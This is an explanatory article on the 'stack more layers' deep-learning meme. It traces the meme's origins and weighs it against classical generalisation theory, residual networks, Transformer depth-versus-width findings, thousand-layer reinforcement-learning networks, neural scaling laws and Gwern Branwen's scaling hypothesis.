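# The "stack more layers" meme and the scaling hypothesis in deep learning

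## The joke, the clown and what they mocked

"Stack more layers" is an internet joke about deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that uses large neural networks. It makes fun of researchers who respond to every difficulty by making the network bigger. People often spell it "stack moar layers", and the best-known version is a comic in which a clown shouts the phrase at a group of careful statisticians. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, a language model far larger than its predecessors, some people began using the phrase seriously, to mean that size alone might lead to general intelligence. The joke is older than GPT-3 and came from a real disagreement, since the textbook mathematics of the time implied that very large networks should fail.

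### Networks, layers and parameters

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and one extra number (the bias), and applies a simple rule to the sum. The most common rule, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, turns negative values into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A layer is a group of units that work on the same input at the same step, and its output becomes the next layer's input. The number of layers is the network's depth, and the number of units in a layer is its width. Training sets the values of the weights and biases, which are called the network's parameters.

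The number of parameters grows quickly. A colour picture 28 pixels square is a list of 2,352 numbers, three for each pixel. A layer of 512 units that takes this picture as input needs 2,352 weights and one bias per unit, which makes 1,204,736 parameters. A final layer of ten units, one for each kind of object the network should recognise, adds 5,130. A network with a single layer between input and output therefore has about 1.2 million parameters, and each further layer of 512 units stacked between them adds another 262,656.

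Training starts from random parameters and a set of examples with known answers. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the network's predictions are. According to Carnegie Mellon lecture notes, people usually reduce the loss by gradient descent, in which a computer works out which small change to each parameter would lower it, makes the change, and repeats. A network can overfit, doing well on its training examples and badly on new ones, like a student who has memorised last year's answer sheet. The difference between its error rates on training examples and new ones is called the generalisation gap, and a large part of machine learning theory consists of attempts to set an upper limit on it.

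### The comic and its relatives

The statisticians in the comic are worried about overfitting, and they discuss the VC dimension of their kernel and the structural risk. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two examples are, so that a program can judge a new example by its similarity to old ones. VC dimension measures how flexible a family of models is, and structural risk combines a model's training error with a penalty for that flexibility. The clown, who stands for neural-network research, then gives his only advice, which is to stack more layers.

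The comic's author and the date of its first posting remain unknown. The earliest dated trace of the joke is the name of an image file in the *'RL' directory* on the website of Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist. The name begins with the date 24 December 2017 and continues "gwern-meme-nnlayers-alphagozero". The file is probably the picture captioned "AlphaGo Zero: 'just stack moar layers lol!'" in Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), though it is unclear whether the picture includes a clown. The date would fit a joke about crude methods winning, because DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had published AlphaGo Zero two months earlier, in October 2017. This Go program dropped the human game records its predecessor had learned from and played better without them.

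The contrast also appears in prose. On Grapevine, an anonymous workplace forum, JumpyTaco's post *The 2 types of Data Science/Machine Learning guys you see at work* contrasted people who adjust kernels and balance sources of error with people whose first instinct is to "add more layers". Someone replied that this was the difference between a doctorate and a bachelor's degree in technology. The joke carries some snobbery, which can run in either direction, since the clown's method may be the one that works.

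Researchers had been joking about depth for years before 2017. In 2014 *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network for recognising images. The paper's first reference is a web page about "we need to go deeper", a catchphrase from jokes about the 2010 film *Inception*, and the network's building block is also named Inception. The joke conflates depth with size. GoogLeNet had more layers than the eight-layer network that had won the same image-recognition contest two years earlier, but roughly a twelfth as many parameters, because its designers had concentrated on making each layer efficient.

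By February 2016 the data-science site KDnuggets could expect its readers to get the reference. Its *Cartoon* (2016) shows "Professor Heff Ginton", a spoonerism of the neural-network pioneer Geoff Hinton, breaking through the barriers of deep learning with even deeper deep learning.

In May 2017 the webcomic xkcd mocked trial and error in general in strip 1838, "Machine Learning", which would apply to the statisticians' kernels as well as to the clown's layers. A figure stands on a heap of linear algebra, the mathematics of lists and tables of numbers. Data goes in at one end and answers come out at the other, and if the answers are wrong, you stir the heap until they look right. According to explain xkcd's *1838*, a page on a fan-written wiki, this vague account is close to how well most experts understand their own techniques. The strip was still circulating among students in March 2020,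 when a collector of internet folklore recorded it from a computer-science student at the California Institute of Technology, according to Dartmouth's *This is Your Machine Learning System?*.

The comic's clown is easy to confuse with the one in "Putting on clown makeup", a meme template that dates from May 2019 and uses stills from a 2015 video. In the template, a man paints his face in four stages, each shown beside a claim more foolish than the last. People have used it in arguments about AI, but to mock sceptics who underrated neural networks, whereas the comic's clown is an enthusiast who trusts them. In one example, the claims are that text written by machines will always contain grammatical errors, and that image generators like DALL-E are impossible and their published samples must be cherry-picked. That example dates from January 2021 at the earliest, when OpenAI announced DALL-E.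 It is unclear whether anyone has put the phrase "stack more layers" on the makeup template, and no dated example has turned up.

### Why the statisticians had a point

If someone fixes a classifier (a rule that assigns labels to examples) in advance and tests it on 50,000 random examples, its error rate on them will typically be within half a percentage point of its true error rate. Training, however, searches an enormous family of classifiers and keeps one that did well on those particular examples. The larger the family, the more likely it is that the chosen classifier did well by chance. Windows on Theory's *A blitz through classical statistical learning theory* (2021), notes for a university seminar, gives a short proof that the possible gap between the two error rates grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of classifiers and shrinks with the square root of the number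 of examples.

Counting does not work for families with infinitely many members, such as all the straight lines in a plane. The Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis instead asked how many points a family can label in every possible way. Three points at the corners of a triangle can be labelled black or white in eight ways, and for each of these some straight line puts the black points on one side and the white ones on the other. Any four points have at least one labelling that no line can separate. If they form a square, one such labelling makes two opposite corners black and the other two white. A family's VC dimension, named after the two mathematicians' initials, is the largest number of points for which *some* arrangement allows every labelling. It is three for lines in the plane and *k* + 1 for flat boundaries in a space with *k* dimensions.

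A standard bound, due to Vapnik, then runs as follows. Let *n* be the number of training examples and *d* the VC dimension, and choose a small probability δ of being wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the family satisfies

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{d\,(\ln(2n/d)+1)+\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}$$

where "test error" means the expected error on new examples from the same source. The formula covers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture shows a cat.

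With 50,000 training images and δ at 5%, a family of VC dimension 100 has a ceiling of about 13 percentage points on the gap, which is a usable guarantee. A flat boundary drawn directly through the 2,352 pixel values has a VC dimension of 2,353 and a ceiling of about 47 points, which is already poor when random guessing is right half the time. At a VC dimension of about 19,000, the ceiling passes 100 points and no longer excludes anything.

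A network with more than a million parameters lies far beyond that. *Is ERM enough?* (2023), a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, cites nearly matching upper and lower limits on the VC dimension of ReLU networks, which grows roughly as the number of parameters times the depth, with a further logarithmic factor. Even with a cautious figure of a million for the VC dimension, *d* is larger than 2*n*, so the formula no longer applies as written. The step in the proof that counts possible labellings must instead use the crudest count, two to the power of 2*n*. The square root then comes to about 1.18, which means the test error will be at most 118 percentage points higher than the training error. This guarantees nothing, since no error rate can exceed 100%.

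The clown's advice therefore increases VC dimension, which the statisticians want to control, because a new layer adds parameters and depth, and VC dimension rises with both. Their own remedy was structural risk minimisation. Course notes from UBC describe starting with a huge family of models, possibly one of infinite VC dimension, and dividing it into a series of smaller families. The learner then picks the model with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty for the complexity of its family, so it chooses a more complex model only if that model fits the data much better.

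The recipe rests on what statisticians call the bias-variance tradeoff. A family of models that is too simple cannot express the truth (bias), while a rich one needs more data to narrow down its members, and the choice among them depends too much on accidents of the sample (variance). The right size is somewhere in between. Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat applied this reasoning to neural networks in 1992 and concluded that the networks of the day were largely inadequate for hard problems of machine perception. They thought the important properties would have to be built in by hand. Windows on Theory's *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* quotes their 1992 article and judges it completely wrong in hindsight. Their view was still reasonable, since the tradeoff is real and they took it to hold for neural networks as for every other flexible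 method.

### Networks that memorise noise

An empty bound leaves open whether large networks overfit. A defender of the theory could still hope that the networks were less flexible in practice than their parameter counts implied, perhaps because gradient descent could reach only the well-behaved ones. Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio, Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Oriol Vinyals removed most of that hope with a simple experiment in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021), a first version of which they had circulated in November 2016.

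Zhang and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, and replaced every training label with a random one. A picture of a frog was now as likely to be labelled "truck" as anything else, so there was no pattern linking pictures to labels for a network to learn. They then trained ordinary networks on this data with the same settings they had used for the true labels. A small variant of GoogLeNet with about 1.65 million parameters learned the random label of every training picture, but on the test pictures it did no better than chance, about 10%. They also replaced the pictures with random pixels, and networks memorised those too.

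With the true labels, the same network again reached 100% on the training pictures, but it also classified about 86% of the test pictures correctly. Standard precautions against overfitting, such as randomly cropping the pictures and penalising large weights, raised that to 89%. These precautions can't have been the main reason the network generalised, since it did nearly as well without them.

Only the labels differed between the two runs. The family of networks, the training method, the pictures and the number of examples were the same, yet the gap between training and test accuracy went from 14 points to 90. Any upper bound computed without looking at the labels has to cover both runs, so it can't be lower than 90 points, which is too high to explain a gap of 14. Windows on Theory makes the general point that, for practical networks, a meaningful bound has to take account of how the labels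 relate to the data. VC dimension ignores that relationship. Rademacher complexity, a later measure of how well a family can match random labels on the actual examples, does no better, because the experiment had just shown that these networks could match them almost perfectly.

If only a fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels are random, training accuracy stays near 100% while test accuracy falls as the fraction grows. The networks fit the noise and still learn whatever regularity remains. Memorising does not require a very large network. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network needs only 2*n* + *k* weights to reproduce any labelling of *n* examples with *k* numbers each. For 50,000 pictures of 2,352 numbers each, that is 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the small network with one middle layer.

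The experiment took away one explanation without supplying another. Mikhail Belkin, Daniel Hsu, Siyuan Ma and Soumik Mandal supplied part of a replacement when they described a pattern they called double descent. The pattern can be illustrated by fitting a curve to noisy points. A curve with too few bends is too stiff to fit them well. With more bends it begins to fit the noise, and when it has just enough to pass through every point, it swings wildly between them. The classical advice is to stop well short of this stage. If the curve is allowed still more bends, however, there are many ways to pass through all the points, and under certain conditions gradient descent settles on the curve with the smallest coefficients, which tends to be smoother. Test error then falls again. On this account, the statisticians were right about models up to a certain size, but the networks of the 2010s were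 often larger.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the older theory survives. Isola (2024), in *Lecture 6* of a deep-learning course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, states as fact that deep networks violate certain parts of classical generalisation theory. According to the UBC slides, the theory also assumes a learner that finds the model with the lowest training error, which nobody does for neural networks because it is computationally intractable. Sterkenburg (2025), by contrast, defends structural risk minimisation as a reason for trading fit against simplicity. One can accept this defence of the method as a rule for good inference and still grant that VC dimension doesn't explain why a network with a million parameters works.

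None of this proves the clown right, because when Zhang and colleagues trained networks on the true labels, the kind of layer mattered far more than two extra layers of the old kind. A plain network with a single middle layer of 512 units and 1,209,866 parameters got about 50% of the test pictures right. Adding two more layers of the same width brought it to 1,735,178 parameters and raised its score to 52 or 53%. The relative of GoogLeNet scored 86% with slightly fewer parameters than that larger network. Its layers were convolutions, which apply one small set of weights at every position in the picture, so the network does not have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner.

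## What happened when researchers added layers

Bengio and LeCun (2007) reported in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* that the vast majority of neural-network research used a single hidden layer, meaning one layer between input and output, because networks with more than two or three layers were hard to train. They named two exceptions, convolutional networks and the deep belief networks that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had described in 2006.

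Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun thought shallowness was a serious limitation. They counted kernel methods, the statisticians' tools in the comic, as shallow too, because a kernel machine has only two steps, scoring similarities and adding up the scores. It can approximate any function, but some functions require an enormous number of units or examples. A deep network can build complicated features out of simpler ones. This argument for depth came well before there was a reliable way to train deep networks.

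### The degradation problem

By 2015 researchers could train networks with tens of layers, because they had better ways of choosing the starting weights and had begun to insert steps that rescale the numbers passing through a network. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), He, Zhang and two colleagues at Microsoft asked, in nearly the same words as the joke, whether learning better networks is "as easy as stacking more layers".

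Adding layers did not always improve ordinary networks, which Kaiming He and colleagues called "plain." On CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs used in the random-label experiment, a plain network with 56 layers made more errors on the test pictures than one with 20. It also made more errors on the training pictures, so overfitting was not the cause. The researchers called this loss of accuracy "degradation."

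This result is strange because a deeper network can always copy a shallower one. Adding 36 layers that pass on their input unchanged to the trained 20-layer network would produce a 56-layer network with exactly the same error. So there are settings for the 56-layer network that perform as well as the 20-layer network, but gradient descent failed to find them.

The fix was to make copying easy. A plain group of layers has to produce its whole output from scratch. He and colleagues had each group compute only a correction, which the network then adds to the group's input:

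$$y = F(x) + x$$

Here *x* is the list of numbers entering the group, *F*(*x*) is what the group's layers compute from it, and *y* is the output passed to the next group. If the group works best by passing *x* on unchanged, training only has to push its weights towards zero. Adding *x* needs no extra parameters and almost no extra computing. He and colleagues called *F*(*x*) the residual, and these networks are called residual networks, or ResNets.

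The added *x* also helps the training signal reach the early layers. Gradient descent adjusts an early layer according to how a small change in that layer's output would affect the loss. Calculating that effect means multiplying together the sensitivities of all the later layers. Suppose each sensitivity is a single number (in a real network it is a table of numbers) and each is one half. After 50 plain layers the product is less than a millionth of a billionth, so the early layers learn almost nothing. With the added *x*, each factor becomes one plus the sensitivity of *F*. Multiplying out (1 + *a*)(1 + *b*) gives 1 + *a* + *b* + *ab*, and the leading 1 remains however many factors there are. This 1 represents a route by which the signal reaches the early layers without passing through any *F*. The factors can still grow too large, which is one reason deep networks also need the rescaling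 steps.

He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were unlikely to have caused the degradation they had found, although many accounts say that residual connections solved the vanishing gradient problem. Their plain networks already had rescaling steps, and they checked that the gradients were of a healthy size. Training for three times as many iterations didn't remove the degradation. They guessed that deep plain networks might learn extremely slowly, and left the cause for later study.

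The clearest test used ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. Kaiming He and colleagues trained plain and residual networks with 18 and 34 layers. At each depth, the two kinds had the same number of parameters. The table gives the percentage of wrong first guesses on validation pictures, which were not used for training.

| Layers | Plain network | Residual network |
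|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

At 18 layers, the added *x* sped up training but made almost no difference to the final error. Going from 18 to 34 layers raised the error slightly without the added *x*, but lowered it by nearly three points with it. With a slightly different building block, the error fell further, to 22.85% at 50 layers, 21.75% at 101 and 21.43% at 152, so the last 51 layers lowered it by about a third of a point. A combination of six residual networks, two of them with 152 layers, won the 2015 ImageNet contest. The right answer was missing from its five best guesses for 3.57% of the test pictures. The 152-layer network was eight times as deep as VGG-19, a well-known 2014 network, but needed only 11.3 billion operations per picture, compared with 19.6 billion for VGG-19.

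Kaiming He and colleagues then trained a 1,202-layer network on CIFAR-10. Test error had fallen from 8.75% at 20 layers to 6.43% at 110 (the best of five runs, which averaged 6.61%), but it rose to 7.93% at 1,202. Training error was below 0.1%, so optimisation had worked this time. They blamed overfitting, the problem that had worried the statisticians, because the network had 19.4 million parameters and only 50,000 training images. That is plausible, but they did not test it by adding stronger measures against overfitting.

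### Did language models grow by adding layers?

GPT-3 and most other large language models are Transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Each Transformer layer is a block of several steps. One part gathers information from earlier words and another processes the result, and each part adds its output to a running total, as in a residual network. A 96-layer Transformer would therefore have more than 96 layers if they were counted the way ResNet layers are.

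A standard Transformer has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters, so doubling the depth doubles its size and doubling the width quadruples it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this relation to vary the shape of a model while holding its size fixed, and found that changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a width of 1,600. Only models with fewer than two layers or with extreme proportions clearly deviated from the trend.

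Kaplan and colleagues estimated that doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, so closing a 3% gap would take about 50% more parameters. That is still a small increase in loss for a model with seven-eighths fewer layers. The result is also specific to text. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) found that models of images and of mathematics worked best with a width only about five times their depth, making them much deeper and narrower than good language models of the same size.

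OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, grew mostly in width. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it, the full model has twice as many layers as GPT-2 and is nearly eight times as wide. Because size grows with the square of width, the extra width made the model about 59 times larger, and doubling the layers brought the total increase to about 118-fold. The paper also describes a version of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, close to GPT-2's size, that has only 24 layers.

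Newer open models show the same pattern. The table adds two Chinese model families, described in the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and in *Kimi K3*, which Moonshot AI published with its model. These are mixture-of-experts models, in which most layers contain hundreds of alternative sub-networks and use only a few of them for each piece of text. The last column gives the number of parameters in use at any one time.

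| Model | Year | Layers | Width | Width ÷ layers | Parameters | In use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 48 | 1,600 | 33 | 1.5 billion | all |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 96 | 12,288 | 128 | 175 billion | all |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 43 | 4,096 | 95 | 284 billion | 13 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 61 | 7,168 | 118 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 93 | 7,168 | 77 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

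Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and three fewer layers. The South Korean model in the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) has 519 billion parameters and 61 layers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has three times as many parameters but the same number of layers. Taken literally, "stack more layers" poorly describes how these models grew. Their designers made the layers wider and later added experts to them.

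### What the extra layers do

Kaplan and colleagues mentioned that depth may matter so little in language models because a deep Transformer behaves like a collection of shallower networks working side by side. Later studies looked for signs of this inside trained models. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) examined the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families and found that layers in the second half contribute much less than those in the first. When they compared shallow and deep models layer by layer, the middle of a shallow model best matched the middle of a deep one, as if the deeper model had spread the same work over more layers. On questions that require several linked facts, they found no evidence that models use extra depth to combine the intermediate answers.

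Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, put a number on this. They assumed that the loss is a sum of separate parts:

$$\text{loss} = \text{floor} + \frac{A}{\text{width}^{\,p}} + \frac{B}{\text{layers}^{\,q}} + \frac{C}{\text{text}^{\,r}}$$

where "text" is the amount of training text, the floor is a level that no model can get below, and the six letters stand for constants to be estimated. They fitted the formula to about 200 results from Chinchilla, a set of language models that DeepMind trained in 2022. The exponent for depth came out at 1.2 ± 0.3, which is consistent with 1. An exponent of 1 means that doubling the number of layers halves the part of the loss that comes from limited depth. The total loss falls by much less, because the other parts stay where they were.

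Averaging would produce this pattern. If many people measure a table independently and average their results, the typical error falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of people. Near the best possible answer, a model's loss grows with the square of its error. So if each layer makes its own imperfect attempt at the same job and the network averages the attempts, the part of the loss due to this error should fall in proportion to one over the number of layers.

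Liu and colleagues checked this against the internal states of Pythia, a family of open language models. In the version with 410 million parameters, the middle layers each changed the internal state by a similar small amount for 99.6% of the words and word fragments tested. In deeper versions, each layer changed it less. Successive changes were only weakly related, which counts against the idea that the layers follow one smooth path in small steps. They also trained small residual networks to imitate a 128-layer one. The exponent rose to about 3 once training had converged if the 128-layer network followed a smooth path, but stayed near 1, as in the language models, if that network's layers were unrelated to each other.

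This makes averaging the likely explanation, and Liu and colleagues also describe it as likely. They chose the formula because it was plausible and fitted well, and they can't exclude other mechanisms that would produce the same pattern. The layers also don't all have to do the same job. When they traced how a Pythia model recalls that the Space Needle is in Seattle, one group of layers seemed to retrieve facts about the building and a later group picked out the city. Averaging could take place within each group.

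If width and depth each reduce their own part of the loss, a model can be too thin or too shallow, which seems to contradict Kaplan and colleagues. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* reconciles the two. It estimates that the best width is about 70 times the number of layers, but that any width from 30 to 180 times the number of layers raises the reducible part of the loss by less than 5%. All five models in the table fall within that range, although the estimate comes from models without experts and may not apply exactly to the newer ones.

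Direct comparisons also suggest a broad optimum. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared two models with 1.01 billion parameters each and found that 36 layers consistently beat 9 wider ones. *The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026) found that, at around 7 billion parameters, a 64-layer model had a loss 0.12 nats higher than a 32-layer one. The deeper model had 7% fewer parameters, too few to explain the gap.

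### Robots with a thousand layers

Depth made a far larger difference in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. Networks in this field usually have two to five layers. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained much deeper ones to control simulated robots. The robots had no demonstrations or rewards designed to guide them, so they had to explore to learn how to reach a given place or put an object there. One network, the actor, chose the movements, while another, the critic, learned to predict which future states a movement was likely to lead to. The critic learned this by distinguishing later states in the same attempt from states in other attempts.

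Performance was the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spent near its goal. Going from 4 layers to 64 improved it on all ten tasks. A humanoid robot went from 12.6 steps to 649, and a four-legged "ant" in a winding maze went from 11.4 to 286. A robot arm pushing an object improved proportionally less, from 308 to 762. The largest ratio, 1,051-fold, is misleading because the robot, a humanoid in a big maze, went from 0.06 steps to 59 and still spent most of its time away from the goal.

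The robots' behaviour changed as well. With 4 layers the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the target, and with 16 it walked. In a maze with a wall in the way, the humanoid collapsed on the ground with 64 layers and learned to vault over the wall with 256. Performance in that maze kept improving up to 1,024 layers, though only the critic was that deep. The actor had 512 layers because deeper actors became unstable at the start of training. Training took 134 hours at the greatest depth and about 3 hours with 4 layers.

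Some of this gain came from depth itself, not just from size. On three tasks, a network with 8 layers of 256 units beat one with 4 layers of 2,048 units, which has far more parameters. Deeper networks also collected better data. Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same recorded experience. The deep one did much better than the shallow one when a deep network had collected that experience, but both did badly when a shallow network had collected it.

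These results don't refute Liu and colleagues. Four layers is a very shallow start, and if the depth-related part of a loss falls as one over the number of layers, the first few doublings bring most of the benefit. The measures also differ, since a language model's loss falls smoothly, while a robot either gets over the wall or doesn't. But averaging alone doesn't easily explain the robots' sudden jumps in ability. A 4-layer critic seemed to score positions in a maze by straight-line distance from the goal, ignoring the walls, whereas a 64-layer critic had learned the maze's layout.

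Depth helped only under certain conditions. The networks used residual connections, and they did significantly worse without the rescaling steps. Several standard reinforcement-learning methods gained nothing beyond four layers. When the robots had to learn from a fixed set of recordings, without exploring on their own, extra depth helped little or not at all and sometimes made performance much worse.

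### Language models beyond 100 layers

Researchers have recently tried similar depths in language models, and the degradation problem has reappeared. *LayerRoPE* (2026) tested Pre-Norm, the most common modern Transformer design, which rescales the numbers entering each part of a layer. The Pre-Norm models stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512, although the 512-layer result comes from a single run.

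The added *x* may be part of the cause. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that each layer adds to the running total with equal weight, so as the total grows, each layer's share of it shrinks. The remedies change how the layers are connected. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, replaced the plain addition with an adjustable mixture of the old and new values and trained language models with more than 1,000 layers. Their design beat the common one at every depth they compared, from 64 to 1,024 layers. *SpanNorm* (2026) rearranges the rescaling steps and reports training loss that keeps falling from 32 to 512 layers. But its test models all had the same narrow width of 384, so the deeper ones also had more parameters, and the gain can't be attributed to depth alone.

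Moonshot AI took a related approach in Kimi K3, using a method called Attention Residuals. Each layer computes how much weight to give the outputs of earlier layers instead of receiving their plain sum. To save memory, the method can group layers into blocks and weight the blocks instead. Moonshot's announcement, Kimi (2026), presents this as a way to improve the flow of information through the model's 93 layers.

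## GPT-3 and the phrase as a serious claim

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss depends heavily on its size but hardly at all on its shape, and they published formulas for the effect of size. OpenAI relied on that work when it planned GPT-3, which it announced four months later. The formulas gave people a reason to take "stack more layers" seriously, because they turned "bigger is better" into a testable prediction.

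### Scaling laws

A language model reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

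Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When a model had plenty of text and training time, its loss depended on its number of parameters, *N*, as follows:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

This is a power law, which means that multiplying *N* by a given factor always changes the loss by the same proportion. Ten times as many parameters, for example, multiply the loss by 0.84. A power law appears as a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. The researchers found similar lines for the amount of text, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute, with an exponent of 0.050.

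The lines showed no sign of bending, but halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters, or about a million times as much compute. The lines must eventually level off at a loss above zero, because no model can predict text perfectly.

It is less clear why the loss should follow a power law. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) attributes the power law to the data. Natural data contains a few common patterns and many progressively rarer ones, so each further pattern that a larger model learns improves its predictions by less. On this view, a well-designed network mainly reveals a regularity already in the text.

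Kaplan and colleagues also calculated how best to use more compute. For a tenfold increase, they advised training a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. This was close to the meme's advice to "stack more layers", except that it called for more parameters rather than more layers.

### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model that uses all its parameters on every token. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next token, using 300 billion tokens of text. It could learn a surprising amount from its prompt, the text a user gives it to continue. Given a few solved examples of a task, it could often solve the next one without any change to its parameters.

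The LAMBADA test shows how this works. The model has to supply the last word of a passage, and the right word depends on something mentioned much earlier. An ordinary language model may begin a longer continuation, because nothing in the passage indicates that only one word is missing. OpenAI put a few completed fill-in-the-blank passages in the prompt, from which GPT-3 could infer that the answer was a single word. It got 86.4% right, compared with 76.2% without examples and 68.0% for the previous best system. The same format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points, so the benefit of the examples depended on model size.

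Sceptics had also pointed out that roughly doubling the largest models, from 8 to 17 billion parameters, had improved the LAMBADA score by only 1.5%, and they concluded that further growth in hardware and data "is not the path forward". *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* quotes them and cites GPT-3's score in response. Within months, the sceptics had turned out to be wrong about this benchmark. A bug had left some test passages in the training text, but OpenAI's analysis found that this had a negligible effect on the LAMBADA score.

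Other results were weaker. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-3 got 29.9% right with examples in the prompt, while an 11-billion-parameter model trained specifically for such questions got 36.6%. GPT-3 also did poorly at judging whether one sentence follows from another. As Kaplan and colleagues had forecast, the loss kept following their trend line for compute over two more orders of magnitude, with little or no deviation.

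According to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, even 100,000 parameters should have been too many by the measure that the comic's statisticians trusted. GPT-3 avoided severe overfitting partly because it rarely saw the same text twice, so memorising a passage would have been little help. Its largest source, a filtered collection of web pages, supplied 60% of the training mix, and training used less than half of that collection.

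### Two scaling hypotheses

Nostalgebraist (2020), a blogger who had written a good deal about GPT-2, called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2". Gwern Branwen accepted that description but drew the opposite conclusion from it, arguing that if only size had changed, size must have produced the new abilities. Branwen made the case in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, dated 28 May 2020, which began as a section of the newsletter *May 2020 News* (Gwern, 2020).

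The strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that keeps working as it grows, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. Branwen thought OpenAI was betting on this. Under the weak scaling hypothesis, which Branwen attributed to DeepMind, size matters, but researchers must still find the right algorithms, as if rebuilding a mammal's brain one module at a time. Believers in either hypothesis would buy more computers, but they disagree about how much remains to be invented.

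Even the strong version requires an architecture that keeps working as it grows, whereas the clown calls only for more layers. This requirement excludes the plain networks that got worse at 56 layers. The hypothesis also includes data, which the joke leaves out. In one of Branwen's examples, programs learning to play video games did worse on unseen levels when trained on hundreds of levels, but began to cope with new ones when trained on thousands.

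### Why predicting text might require reasoning

Branwen's central argument follows a model through training, using rough figures for its loss per character in bits (one bit is about 0.69 nats). A random guess at the next character gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning how common letters and spaces are lowers this to about 5, learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to occur together brings it below 3. At about 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. Between 1 and 2, the text sounds human for a few sentences at a time. People predicting the next character reach about 0.7.

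By this stage the remaining errors barely affect the average. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that has no idea whether "he" or "she" comes next loses one bit at that word. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, that is about 0.014 bits per character, although any reader would notice the mistake. Other errors are rarer still, such as a character who dies and then speaks ten sentences later, or ice cream that melts in a freezer. To avoid them, a model has to keep track of people, objects and causes. Branwen concluded that the last small improvements in loss demand the most intelligence.

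A model could instead memorise answers. A stored list of sums, for example, is easier to learn at first than a method for adding. But the internet contains far more sums than a network can store, so with enough text the method predicts better than the list and takes up less room. In this way, size and enough data together might produce general skills that nobody designed.

Branwen found this argument logically sound but unconvincing, and compared it to a magic trick. A perfect predictor would have to understand what it reads, but it doesn't follow that training will ever produce one. The text needed to train it might not exist. The loss might fall so slowly that models would have to grow by a hundred orders of magnitude, or abstract thought might require a different architecture. A model might use all its capacity to memorize facts and never learn to reason.

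GPT-3 persuaded Branwen that the method works. It removed some of the doubts, because the loss kept falling as predicted and a new skill appeared. But it was still far from the human level. Branwen guessed from patchy comparisons that GPT-3 made about twice as much error as a person, and calculated, in an extrapolation he called irresponsible, that closing the gap would take 2.2 million times its compute. He answered "I don't know" when the essay's question-and-answer passage asked what larger models would learn, and nobody else knew which abilities would appear at which loss either.

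### The AlphaGo Zero caption

The AlphaGo Zero picture captioned "just stack moar layers lol!" appears in the essay's passage on what Branwen calls the "blessings of scale", the observation that networks learn faster and more reliably as they and their problems get bigger. The caption applies the clown's line to a program that had beaten its more elaborate predecessor, so the joke now mocks the people who built that predecessor.

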